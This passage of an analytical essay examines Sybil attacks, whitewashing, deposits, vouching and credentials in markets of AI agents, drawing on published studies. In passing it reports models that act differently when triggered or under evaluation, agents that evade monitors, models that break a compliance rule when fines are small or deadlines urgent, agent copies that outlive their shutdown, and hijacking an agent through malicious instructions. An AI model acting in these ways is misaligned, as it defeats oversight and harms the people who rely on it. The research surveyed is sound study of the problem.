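Friedman and Resnick say fees have one advantage over deposits, which is that no central authority has to decide whether somebody has misbehaved. Other members still have to notice bad behaviour and avoid the offender, who would otherwise have no reason to buy another name, but each member can judge the behaviour separately.

The stake formula assumes that the market catches every thief and takes the whole stake. If the market can prove only half of all thefts, the stake in the $100 example has to rise from $41 to about $83. If it also takes only half the stake from the thieves it catches, the required stake is about $174, more than the customers have entrusted to the agent. Deposits also create a risk for honest agents, who could lose theirs through a mistaken judgement.

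Software can check for some offences. *MEV-ACE* (2026) proposes a system for ordering blockchain transactions fairly, in which participants submit sealed commitments and open them later. Each name requires a deposit, and the system takes part of it if a commitment stays sealed, which any computer can check. Each name can also submit only a limited number of commitments at a time. If the limit is two and the deposit is $100, anyone who wants to submit 100 extra commitments at once needs 50 more names and has to lock up another $5,000.

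Junk data and negligent advice are harder for software to detect. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a design for an economy of AI agents in which software can freeze suspicious work but people decide on sanctions. Gatta and colleagues describe a draft standard, ERC-8183, under which a customer's payment is held until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. This reduces what a dishonest seller can steal, as long as the evaluator is competent and honest.

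### What each method costs honest newcomers

To replace the stake in the $100 example, a fee would have to bring the total cost of restarting to $45. Every newcomer would have to pay the fee before earning anything, even one whose customers had entrusted it with only $1. At the same 41% rate, that newcomer's deposit would be 41 cents, refunded if it behaved well.

Waiting periods and proof of work require no upfront payment or judge, but they waste time or electricity. Friedman and Resnick object to slow registration procedures for this reason, since the newcomer's loss benefits nobody.

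| Method | Who bears the cost | Can they recover it? | Must somebody judge misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Every newcomer, and cheats again each time they return | No, unless the market shares out the fees | No central judge, but others must recognise and avoid offenders |
| Deposit | Honest agents lose the use of the money, and cheats can lose the money itself | Yes, unless the market slashes it | Yes, by a person or an automatic rule |
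| Waiting period | Every newcomer, especially those who need income soon | No | No central judge, but others must recognise and avoid offenders |
| Proof of work | Everyone who has to do the work, especially those with slow hardware | No | No central judge, but others must recognise and avoid offenders |

Deposits place the smallest lasting burden on honest newcomers, as long as the market can judge misconduct reliably. But they can still exclude people who have no savings and cannot borrow. These newcomers may need an established member to put up the deposit or vouch for them.

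## Vouching and the limits it puts on false identities

An established member vouches for a newcomer by telling others to trust them. A market might accept anyone that, say, three members vouch for. But if an attacker gets three false identities accepted, those three can vouch for as many more as the attacker likes.

### Why counting endorsements fails

Douceur asked whether the members of a network could keep out false names without a central authority. In his model, computers know one another only through messages. Members can tell that two names belong to different computers only if the computers behind them do something that one computer could not do alone. A member might, for example, send a puzzle to every name and reject any name that does not return a solution within a minute.

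This test counts computers correctly only if they are about equally powerful. A computer with ten times the power of the weakest one the network admits can solve ten puzzles in the minute and pass as ten names.

The member also has to test all names at the same time. Otherwise an attacker with one ordinary computer can solve the puzzle for one name after another without limit. A storage test partly avoids this. The member sends each name a large file of random data and keeps asking for pieces of it, so the attacker cannot free the space for another name. But the file has to fill most of a computer's storage, which leaves honest members little room for anything else.

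Members could save effort by accepting names that others have already tested, but Douceur shows that vouching has the same weaknesses as direct testing. If a name needs three vouchers, an attacker with three times the minimum computing power can pass three tests, then use those three names to vouch for any number of untested names.

Even an attacker with the weakest permitted computer can get many names accepted if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 100 honest members, it can take three members' tests under one name, three others' under a second, and so on, until it has 33 names, each vouched for by three honest members. A network that can tolerate a third of its names being false can therefore tolerate only about 1% of its members being attackers.

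Without a central authority, members must have nearly equal resources and must all test every name at the same time. If they accept vouching, they must also require more members to vouch for each name than there are faulty members in the whole network. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

His model leaves out where computers are. Bazzi and Konjevod's *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* uses the time messages take to travel. Suppose two honest computers, A and B, are 1,000 kilometres apart, and the only attacker is 300 kilometres from A. The attacker can delay its replies to seem further away but cannot make them arrive sooner than the distance allows, so none of its names can pass as within 500 kilometres of B. Anyone who stores a file with ten names near A and ten near B knows that at least ten different computers hold it, even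 without knowing which names are false.

That is useful for backups but less useful for a market, because the test cannot show who controls a machine. One principal could rent computers near both A and B.

### Copying the whole network

A market could score each name on the whole pattern of who endorses whom, instead of just counting endorsements. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that people can use false names to manipulate any such score that treats all names alike, unless it gives everybody the same score.

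The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the entire network. Suppose six people trade with one another, and Ana has the highest score and Leo the lowest. Leo creates six new names, one for each person including himself, and has them endorse one another in the same pattern as the originals. He needs nobody's help because he controls all six new names.

The network now has two identical halves. Ana and her copy have matching positions, so any rule based only on the pattern of connections must give them the same score. Leo therefore owns a name that ranks equal to Ana's.

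The trick fails if the scores start from a particular judge. Suppose Ana follows endorsements outward from herself. She reaches the people she trades with, but no endorsement leads from them to the copies, so the copies get nothing. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, report that Cheng and Friedman also showed that some rules that treat names differently can resist false names. But each member may then see different scores, so the market can no longer publish a single score for each seller.

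### Trust with a limited capacity

Vouching can start from the person deciding whom to trust if each endorsement has a limit. Suppose Ana will risk up to $5 on Ben's word and $4 on Carla's. Ben vouches for Leo up to $2, and Carla vouches for him up to $1. Ana can then trust Leo with up to $3, even though she trusts Ben and Carla with a total of $9.

Leo now creates a thousand names and has them vouch for one another for a million dollars each. This gains him nothing, because any trust from Ana still has to pass through the links from Ben and Carla, which carry $3 in total. He can divide that $3 among his names however he likes.

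A cut is a set of links that separates a source from a destination, and the flow between the two cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. Leo can do whatever he likes on his own side of the cut, but only honest people can increase the capacity of the links that cross it.

The $3 limit covers all his names together only if each use of trust reduces what is left. If Ana scores every name separately, each of the thousand gets $3, and she could lose $3,000 by trusting them all. Stannat and colleagues make this point about scores based on the maximum flow. No false name can score higher than the attacker, but the combined score of the false names grows without limit.

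Stannat and colleagues also correct a 2011 proof by Seuken and Parkes that seemed to rule out rules of this kind, even those that start from a judge. The proof concerns networks whose members work for one another. Suppose Leo has done work for Ana, and a stranger then does work for Leo. A rule that rewards all useful work should give the stranger some credit with Ana. But Leo could have invented both the stranger and the work, and Ana could not tell, so she might work for a false identity.

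Seuken and Parkes concluded that Leo could gain infinitely more work than he had done. Stannat and colleagues point out that he first had to do real work for Ana, and Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. In their view, a network can keep going as long as there is a limit to how much an attacker can gain relative to what the attacker contributes.

### Early defences based on friendship

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) applied similar reasoning to social networks, but they limited the number of false accounts instead of the amount at risk. Each user traces random paths along links between friends and accepts another user if their paths meet. An attacker can create any number of accounts, but paths from those accounts can reach honest users only through the attacker's links to real people, called attack edges.

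In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 false accounts for each attack edge (a link between a false account and an honest user), and it had no limit once there were more than about 15,000 such edges. SybilLimit accepted about 10 per edge, with up to roughly 100,000 edges. An attacker with 1,000 attack edges could therefore get about two million false accounts past SybilGuard but about 10,000 past SybilLimit. For a network of *n* honest users, the number accepted per edge grows in proportion to √*n* log *n* with SybilGuard and to log *n* with SybilLimit.

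Both protocols assume that random paths soon spread across the whole network, and that attackers form few links to honest users. The second assumption did not hold on the Chinese social network RenRen, where fake accounts had few links to one another but many to real users. A limit of ten false accounts per link does not restrict an attacker that has several links for every account. Researchers have also described attacks on SybilLimit in which the attacker keeps replacing its false names, a tactic that resembles whitewashing.

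People may accept friend requests carelessly because a mistake rarely harms them. They have more reason to be careful if they lose something when someone they vouched for turns out to be a cheat.

### What a voucher can lose

If people who vouch for a newcomer lose nothing when the newcomer cheats, their endorsements are as easy to fake as any other badge. Liability adds a sanction by making them lose money or standing.

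*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents a system of this kind for AI agents that buy services from one another. A payment goes through only if enough trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the service.

Suppose Ana trusts Ben with $5, Ben trusts Leo with $2, and Ana pays Leo $2 on the strength of Ben's trust:

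| Stage | Ana's available trust in Ben | Ben's available trust in Leo | Ana's direct trust in Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $5 | $2 | $0 |
| While Ana's report is pending | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| After a good report | $5 | $2 | $2 |
| After a neutral report, or none by the deadline | $5 | $2 | $0 |
| After a bad report | $3 | $0 | $0 |

A bad report harms Ben as well as Leo. Ana now trusts Ben with $2 less, which limits what he can sell her and whom else he can introduce.

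Changing names doesn't remove the penalty either. Suppose Leo is Agent 41, and its principal restarts it as Agent 87. The bad report has used up Ben's trust in Agent 41, and nobody yet trusts Agent 87. The principal has to win the trust of another honest party to sell through this network again.

Ana alone decides whether her report is good or bad, so a dishonest buyer in her place could harm honest sellers and the agents who vouched for them. To limit this, the system lets an attacker buy through the honest network only after it has paid honest sellers and given them good reports, apart from a newcomer's first payments. Zhang and colleagues prove that for each dollar an attacker pays honest agents, it can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between them, where *H* is the largest number of links a payment may pass through.

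With *H* set to 16, an attacker in a network built to show the worst case destroyed the maximum of $15 for every dollar it spent. In a network based on real payments, the average across different values of *H* peaked at $3.60. The attacker's real expense may be lower than these figures imply, because it receives services for its money and a seller might refund it.

### Bought endorsements and accomplices

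Leo could also pay Ben to vouch for him. Whether Ben would agree depends on how much the trust he would lose is worth to him. Suppose each dollar of Ana's trust brings Ben a dollar of business every month, on which he earns 6 cents. If he values each month's income at 90% of the previous month's, each dollar of trust is worth 60 cents to him. Gatta and colleagues used the same calculation for an agent's future fees.

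Losing $2 of trust would then cost Ben $1.20. Leo can take $2 from Ana, so he could pay Ben $1.50 and both men would gain. If Ben valued next month's income at 95%, the deal would cost him $2.40 and he would refuse. If he were about to leave the market, he would lose nothing and might sell his endorsement for very little. A market can make such deals less attractive by also requiring a deposit from people who vouch for others.

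Honest members' losses remain limited even if Ben is Leo's accomplice. Ben is then on the attacker's side of the cut, so the links that cross it are Ana's $5 link to Ben and Carla's $1 link to Leo. Ben and Leo can together take $6 instead of $3. An attacker therefore gains most by recruiting members whom many others trust.

### Payment limits for AI agents

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 trust links, built from Ethereum payments made between late January and early August 2026. They treated five groups of accounts as attackers and gave each group up to 10,000 extra names. Honest agents could never lose more to a group than the capacity of the links leading into it, however many names were added.

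For comparison, they tried two simpler rules that set payment limits from the number or value of good reviews. With 10,000 false names, attackers could receive 10,000 times as much under these rules as under AgentValve. But the size of this gap follows from the set-up, because each name could receive as much under the simpler rules as the whole group could under AgentValve. The test mainly confirms that the software matches the proof.

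A limit on trust also blocks some honest payments. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 possible payments of at most about $12 each. The network did not have enough trust to carry 44 of them by any route. Even with up to eight paths of up to ten links each, only 50 payments went through.

With the same settings, every sampled payment went through in a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each. The real network had about one and a half links per account. Its members could extend more trust to let more honest payments through, but any extra trust that reaches an attacker also increases how much the attacker can steal.

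The system's running cost is a problem for small purchases. At the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used, approving even the simplest payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, while the average sale in the market that Ramji and colleagues studied was about nine cents.

The proof limits what honest agents can lose at any one time, but not their total losses over time. If a buyer does not notice a fraud before the deadline, the system treats the missing report as neutral and restores the trust, so the seller can steal again. A longer deadline would catch more frauds but tie up trust for longer. Dishonest buyers can already tie up trust deliberately by not reporting.

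A seller can also raise the limit by doing honest work. Ten sales of $10 with good reports create $100 of new trust, which the seller could later abuse all at once. AgentValve does not solve this problem of agents building a reputation before stealing.

### Treating payments as endorsements

Agents in these markets rarely leave reviews, and many reviews in live registries appear to be fake. Ramji and colleagues therefore based their system, Anduin, on payments alone. Anduin recommends sellers but does not limit how much anyone can pay them.

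To judge a seller that Ana has never used, Anduin looks for buyers who have paid both that seller and one that Ana already uses. Suppose Ana has paid a translation service $4. Ben has paid the same service $8 and a data seller $8, while Carla has paid each of them $1. Ramji and colleagues tried three ways to score the data seller:

- The strictest takes the maximum flow from Ana. Her $4 payment is the bottleneck, so the score is 4.
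- The second lets each buyer draw on the full $4 separately. Ben contributes 4 and Carla 1, so the score is 5.
- The third counts Ana's $4 twice because two buyers connect her to the data seller, and lets them share the total. Ben can then contribute all of his $8, so the score is 8.

For 78% of buyers, the strictest version tied several sellers for the top score, so it is a poor guide to choosing a seller. The third version was best at predicting which seller a buyer would try next.

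All three versions limit what false buyers can achieve. An attacker can have its own buyers pay its own seller and lose only the transaction fees. But it has to pay sellers Ana already uses to connect those buyers to her, and that money goes to somebody else. Each false buyer adds no more to the score than it has paid those sellers. If the attacker pays them $100 in total, its score cannot exceed 100, however many false buyers it uses.

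To test Anduin, Ramji and colleagues chose a cut-off date and found 813 buyers who tried a new seller in the following 30 days. They included only sellers that had already had at least two buyers. The third version ranked the seller that the buyer actually chose first in 22.8% of cases. A standard similarity rule, which counts how many buyers with a seller in common with Ana have also paid the candidate, managed 23.2%. Anduin was therefore no better at predicting choices, but it was much more expensive to manipulate:

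| Attacker's aim | Cost under the similarity rule | Cost under Anduin's third version |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| A place in the top 5 for all 813 | $138 | $1,661 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the biggest buyer only | $1.86 | $291 |

Under Anduin, coming first in every buyer's recommendations costs an attacker about 23 times as much, which equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. The cost of a place in the top 25 rises only 11-fold. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could come first in that buyer's recommendations for 2.3% of that amount. If the buyer then gave the attacker even a small share of its business, the attack might pay for itself.

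The proof assumes that Ana does not already use one of the attacker's sellers, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the seller the attacker is promoting. An attacker breaks the second assumption if that seller starts by doing some genuine work for honest buyers. The attacker's payments to honest sellers also buy real services, which it may be able to use or resell.

A more serious weakness is that a payment does not show whether the buyer was happy with the result. When Agent 41 sells junk data, its victims' payments can raise its score with other buyers. Repeat purchases are better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a seller, the third version ranked the right seller first in 25.5% of cases. Anduin makes false popularity expensive, but it has no way to punish a seller for fraud.

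### Newcomers without a sponsor

Systems that follow trust outward from existing members leave out anyone those members do not know. Anduin cannot recommend sellers to a buyer that has never bought anything, and it cannot rank a new seller for Ana until a buyer connected to her has tried it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a vetted list of sellers.

AgentValve lets newcomers buy their first trust. It starts with some agents assumed to be honest, and one of these can extend $10 of trust to a new seller for a nonrefundable $10 fee. A thief that takes $10 from its first customer only recovers the fee, so it can't profit by repeating this under new names, as long as each victim reports the fraud in time. An honest newcomer pays the same $10 and has to earn it back through sales.

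Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a waiting period for a system that ranks AI agents. A new agent starts with little influence and gains more over several reporting periods, or sooner if it puts up a stake or proves what software it runs. A newcomer without money can therefore still join, but like other waiting periods, this one hardly burdens an operator with many identities.

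### Open-source projects that require vouching

Open-source maintainers have started to use vouching because of AI-written contributions. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool that lets projects accept code only from people a trusted member has vouched for (Rudra, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, 2026).

Hashimoto gives his reasons on the project's page, *Vouch*, by mitchellh. Understanding a program and changing it used to take enough effort to put off many unqualified people. With AI tools, anyone can now easily produce plausible but poor code.

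A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of accounts its members have vouched for or denounced. It can choose to block only the denounced accounts, but then an offender can return under a new account, a tactic called whitewashing. If the project accepts only vouched accounts, a new account gives the offender no advantage.

Projects can also read one another's lists, so a single endorsement may let a contributor into several projects. This helps honest contributors, but it also spreads the effects of a careless endorsement. Vouch has no built-in penalty for members who vouch for the wrong person, though a project can add its own.

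Newcomers don't need to know anybody in advance. In Hashimoto's own project, Ghostty, they write a short request in their own words, without AI, and a maintainer decides whether to approve it. Even people who had contributed before the system began have to apply.

*Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) gives figures for a similar filter. Over 90 days, outsiders sent 3,145 submissions to Pi, an open-source AI coding agent. These were either issues (mostly bug reports and requests) or proposed code changes. The project's software automatically closed 2,504 of them because the maintainers had not approved the sender. The maintainers later reopened 17% of those, or 26% if we include issues they dealt with in the code without reopening. They eventually accepted 60 (about 8%) of the 714 code changes that the software had closed.

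The filter therefore shut out a lot of poor work, but about a quarter of the items it closed deserved attention, and the maintainers had to look through the closed items to find them. Without a comparable figure for approved contributors, it is hard to tell how well approval predicts good work.

Godot Engine (2026), which makes software for building games, instead decided that people with three or fewer accepted code changes would need permission before adding features or making major revisions. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve documentation, so the work they do to earn trust is at least useful to the project.

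Some projects no longer accept any code from outsiders. According to Latent Space, the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue automatically close outside code changes, though they still welcome bug reports and discussion. Their maintainers prefer to have their own AI agents write the code. Hashimoto himself expects large open-source projects to stop accepting outside contributions.

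## Whether an AI agent can carry a penalty, and who could carry it instead

Fees, deposits and vouching make an identity harder to replace. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation still cannot govern AI agents built on language models. The operator who runs an agent can keep the same name for years while changing everything behind it, and the agent may learn nothing from a penalty.

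### Eight conditions for reputation

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An agent does something, others judge it, and their judgements form a record under the agent's name. The record then affects who will deal with the agent next. They list eight conditions that this loop needs, and argue that four features of AI agents undermine them:

| Condition | What it requires | Features that undermine it |
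|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party with the record is still the same party later | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | Replacing a name is expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
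| Observability | Others can see conduct or hear about it | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The party and its community both remember what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see the penalty and adjust their own conduct | Detachable memory, free copying |

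People meet these conditions, they argue, because each person has a single body that persists and suffers.

### How agents differ from people

An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored memory without changing its name. Several models can also share the work under one name.

A model's persona, the character it presents, is just as easy to change. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Personas can also drift during ordinary conversations, and some models behave well under evaluation but differently when a trigger appears. An agent's good record may therefore show only how it behaves under the conditions in which it earned that record.

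Using a model does not change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so a penalty leaves no trace in them. The operator can store a note about the penalty and show it to the model next time, but can also delete the note. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been to jail. The agent may write contritely for a while, but the effect ends when the operator clears the conversation. Outsiders can also tamper with stored memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used ordinary queries to plant false memories, with a 98.2% success rate.

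Finally, an operator can delete a punished copy and start an identical one within seconds.

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit these features. An operator can keep a well-rated name and silently replace what runs under it, or whitewash a bad record. Someone can also clone a trusted agent, modify the clone and run it under another name, relying on the resemblance to win trust. Speed makes all this worse, because an agent can build a record from thousands of small honest jobs within hours and then cheat on a large one.

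### Limits instead of reputation

Hu and colleagues want to replace reputation with limits that apply before and during an agent's work. "Configuration binding" would use cryptography to tie a name to an exact model, set of instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with what its operator had declared, and restrict or stop the agent if the two differed. Hu and colleagues leave open how small a change should trigger a reset, and they expect an arms race between monitors and agents that evade them.

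They also answer several objections. A company can have a reputation without having a body because the people behind it can lose their money or jobs, or face prosecution. Operators could still copy or replace a model even if better training makes its persona steadier. A model that kept learning while in use might remember penalties, but its behaviour would also keep shifting, so its record would predict less. People change too, but nobody can duplicate a person or secretly put somebody else behind the same face.

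Another objection is that markets should punish operators instead. Hu and colleagues agree that this works while agents have identifiable operators, but they expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents and some run with nobody in charge.

### Where the argument goes too far

In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues imposed on newcomers preserve most cooperation even when names are free. Hu and colleagues say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when names are free. They mention the dues result elsewhere, but later describe punishing newcomers as "destroying the market".

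They also conclude that no reputation rule can resist Sybil attacks by AI agents. But the theorem they cite, by Cheng and Friedman, covers only rules that treat all names alike, not those that start from one buyer's own trusted contacts.

The claim that sanctions have to hurt the agent is also too strong. Hu and colleagues support it with brain research on the pain of social exclusion. But a market that takes a $40 deposit leaves the principal $40 poorer whether or not the agent feels anything. If an agent's misconduct costs more than it earns, the principal has a reason to rewrite its instructions, change its model or shut it down. The simulated liars in Clark and Kimbrough's model had no feelings or memory, and lying still declined because agents copied successful habits.

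Hu and colleagues say a company can have a reputation because the people behind it bear the losses. By that reasoning, an agent with an identifiable principal can have one too. They also accept that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they classify this as economic regulation, not reputation, though the label doesn't affect whether the deposit deters cheating.

### Experiments on how models respond to penalties

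Sanctions would work sooner if agents changed their own conduct in response, before the principal stepped in. The evidence on whether agents do this is mixed.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the reputation versions, players met randomly chosen partners and saw a record of up to three past rounds. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0%, when everyone defects, to 100%, when everyone cooperates:

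| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game with no record | 7% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% |
| Changing partners, with the records of a partner's earlier partners too | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts that make payments depend on conduct | 80% |

Reputation helped, but much less than contracts that moved points directly. The difference between the two reputation versions is small compared with the reported margins of 14 and 10 percentage points.

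The models punished defectors, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. If buyers behaved like this, sellers would benefit from abandoning even an identity with a good record. However, players lacked a record only in the first round, so the difference may partly reflect a decline in cooperation as the game went on.

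Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. With repeated games against the same partner, the average payoff rose from 59% to 99% because users abandoned the models that did badly, not because the models learned anything. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, because their method requires separate scores for each match-up between models.

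Penalties on a principal can also affect what a model does. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend suppliers to a company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The company would pay any fine.

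When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The deterrence calculation in the section on models predicts roughly this pattern, because an unlikely $2,400 fine is worth risking to save $2,400. Most of the other models were much less sensitive to the small fine when the prompt stated the rule as a requirement.

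News of another company's punishment had an even larger effect. When the rule was worded more mildly and the fine was small, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. Each combination had only 25 runs, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance. These results show that some agents can respond to another's penalty if somebody puts the news into the prompt, although Hu and colleagues argue that agents cannot learn from one another's penalties because each works within its own context. The effect may be fragile, since an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less under the same wording and fine.

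Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, concluding in *MemeEconomy* that removing harmful posts does not deter models from posting them. Ten models competed to earn points by posting memes in a simulated market, which removed some harmful posts. The models chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 34.5% of rounds that did not.

But these figures pool all ten models, and a model that posts more harmful memes will also have more removals. Suppose one model chooses harmful memes 90% of the time and another 20%, and the market removes 30% of harmful posts. Most rounds after a removal will then belong to the first model, so the pooled rate of harmful choices will be 77% after removals and 51% otherwise, even though neither model reacts to removals. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether removal made any model behave better or worse.

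Sakib and colleagues also found that models chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often when told they had to reach an earnings target to stay in the market. Threatening agents with exclusion can evidently encourage misconduct if the exclusion depends on their income instead of their conduct.

Older models also give mixed results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family in a ten-round game where four players each decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. People start by giving about half and give less over time, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models did not revise their expectations of the other players during the game. If so, punishing them partway through might have little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found more variety in a similar game, which it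 also used to study how players enforce norms. Some models built up cooperation and kept it high, while others cooperated less over time, never changed, or swung back and forth. Reid and colleagues describe a problem specific to reputation systems, which is that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise gossip.

A penalty's effect may also depend on how the market explains it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models chose truthful or misleading reports under different audit rules. When the researchers listed each report's expected payoff, models overwhelmingly chose the most profitable one. When models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit, they chose truthful reports much less often, even under the rule that rewarded truth.

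None of this shows how a model would behave if it could escape a bad record. The players in *CoopEval* could not change names. Hu and colleagues accept that the reputation system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) succeeded, but they point out that its agents had persistent identities and stable configurations, and faced no attackers.

### The same name with something else behind it

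Hu and colleagues are right that a name can stay the same while the agent behind it changes. Suppose Agent 41 has two years of good reviews, and its principal replaces the model with a cheaper one that often produces junk. Dues and entry fees don't help, because no new identity has entered the market. Buyers still rely on the record the old model earned. A deposit can still deter deliberate fraud, but buyers can't learn from it that the record is out of date.

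A human business can also change owners and keep its name, but replacing an agent's model takes seconds and may leave no visible sign. The operator may not have chosen the change, because companies that host models often update them without notice.

Configuration binding would reveal the change, but resetting the record after every change could make the record useless. Suppose a market awards a badge after fifty clean jobs. A seller that completes ten jobs a week and updates its software every four weeks would be reset at forty jobs and never earn the badge. But if the market ignored small updates, a principal could make an honest agent dishonest by changing one line of its instructions.

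*InterSAGE* (2026) describes an identity card for agents that is useful even if an agent's record is a poor guide to its behavior. A central registry signs the card, which contains the agent's public key and an identifier derived from its developer, code and deployment setting. The card also limits the permissions the agent can ever have. If those permissions exclude payments above $10, a replacement model cannot make a $1,000 payment, however good the old model's record was.

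### Making the principal the bearer

Hu and colleagues' title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have disagreed about whom to hold responsible when such a person commits a crime. One approach is to hold the body responsible, whichever personality acted. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the body is its principal, who usually stays the same when the agent's parts change and keeps any money the agent steals.

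To punish an agent's principal, a market has to link the agent to them. Ordinary logins check something a person is, has or knows, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that these methods depend on the user having a single body that nobody can copy, which agents lack. Several kinds of credential could link an agent to its principal instead.

**Agent identifiers** are lasting labels for agents. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues for identifiers that carry an agent's safety certificates, its incident history and its deployer's identity. The proposal compares them to aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues object that an agent can change silently, unlike an aircraft, which stays physically the same. An agent's identifier is therefore a weaker guide to future behaviour, but it can still help trace the party responsible. *Who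 is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds digital signatures, so that others can check which agent's key authorised an action.

**Delegation credentials** show which principal an agent acts for and what it may do. For example, Ana might sign a statement that Agent 41 can spend up to $20 for her until Friday. A seller can check the statement before accepting an order, and Ana cannot later deny having authorised a $15 purchase.

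**Personhood credentials** show that their holder is a real person with no other credential from the same issuer. They don't have to reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers work in much the same way.

Reid and colleagues combine these ideas by proposing that each human principal have at most one root credential, and that every agent be bound to a principal in a way others can check. Ana could still run a hundred agents, but if they praised one another, a reputation system could trace all the praise to one principal and disregard it.

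Reid and colleagues propose this as a defense against Sybil attacks, but it could also prevent whitewashing. When Agent 41's principal restarted it as Agent 87, the new agent would trace back to the same root credential, and the market could apply the old penalty. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes also binding the agent's code to the responsible user, so that buyers could tell when the code had changed.

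### Where the link to the principal breaks

A root credential is useful only if others trust its issuer. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Commercial platforms can certify their own agents, but they have no incentive to certify agents that people run on their own computers.

Even with a trusted issuer, a cheat could rent someone else's credential. Friedman and Resnick expected this to be rare, but someone who never plans to use an agent market loses little by being banned from it. If a cheat can make $200 before a ban, paying a stranger $50 for a credential leaves a profit of $150. Making the credential's owner legally liable, or applying the ban in many markets, would make renting it out less attractive, but would also do more harm to anyone punished by mistake.

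Thieves could steal credentials too. *AI Identity* describes tokens that require a fresh signature for each request, so a thief who copies a token also needs the agent's private key. This does not help if an attacker hijacks the agent by feeding it malicious instructions, because the signatures would be genuine and the penalty would fall on the victim. Cancelling a stolen credential is also difficult without a central service. According to Reid and colleagues, current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

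Organisations complicate the rule of one credential per person. If each company can have its own root credential, a cheat can return by registering another company, so starting again costs roughly as much as registration. If the credential must belong to a person, a company with thousands of employees has to choose who bears the penalty for its agents. A dishonest company could pay a figurehead to take that role, which is another way of hiring a credential.

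But Ana loses privacy if everyone can see which agents belong to her, because they can connect the agent that looks for her new job with the one that buys her medicine. Her root credential could instead produce a different pseudonym for each market. Each market could then recognise all her agents and enforce its own bans, but pseudonyms from different markets could not be linked, so a cheat banned from one market could continue in another.

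Some agents have no clear principal. Hu and colleagues' examples include agents started by other agents, abandoned agents that keep running, and agents on blockchains that control their own money. Even when a person is nominally in charge, a long chain of delegation may leave them blamed for actions they could not understand or control. Reid and colleagues warn that copies of an agent may keep acting after an organisation believes it has shut them down, and that others could still trace those actions to the organisation.

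One possible answer is the "algorithmic corporation", an idea Hu and colleagues attribute to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. AI systems would run the company and humans would own it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, so it would have assets to pay a penalty. A market could also refuse agents that have no principal, or require a larger deposit from them, which an agent can forfeit if it controls its own money.

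### Choosing what to punish

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) divides penalties for AI systems into lower rewards, restricted abilities and exclusion from the network. Whichever a market uses, it has to decide what the penalty applies to:

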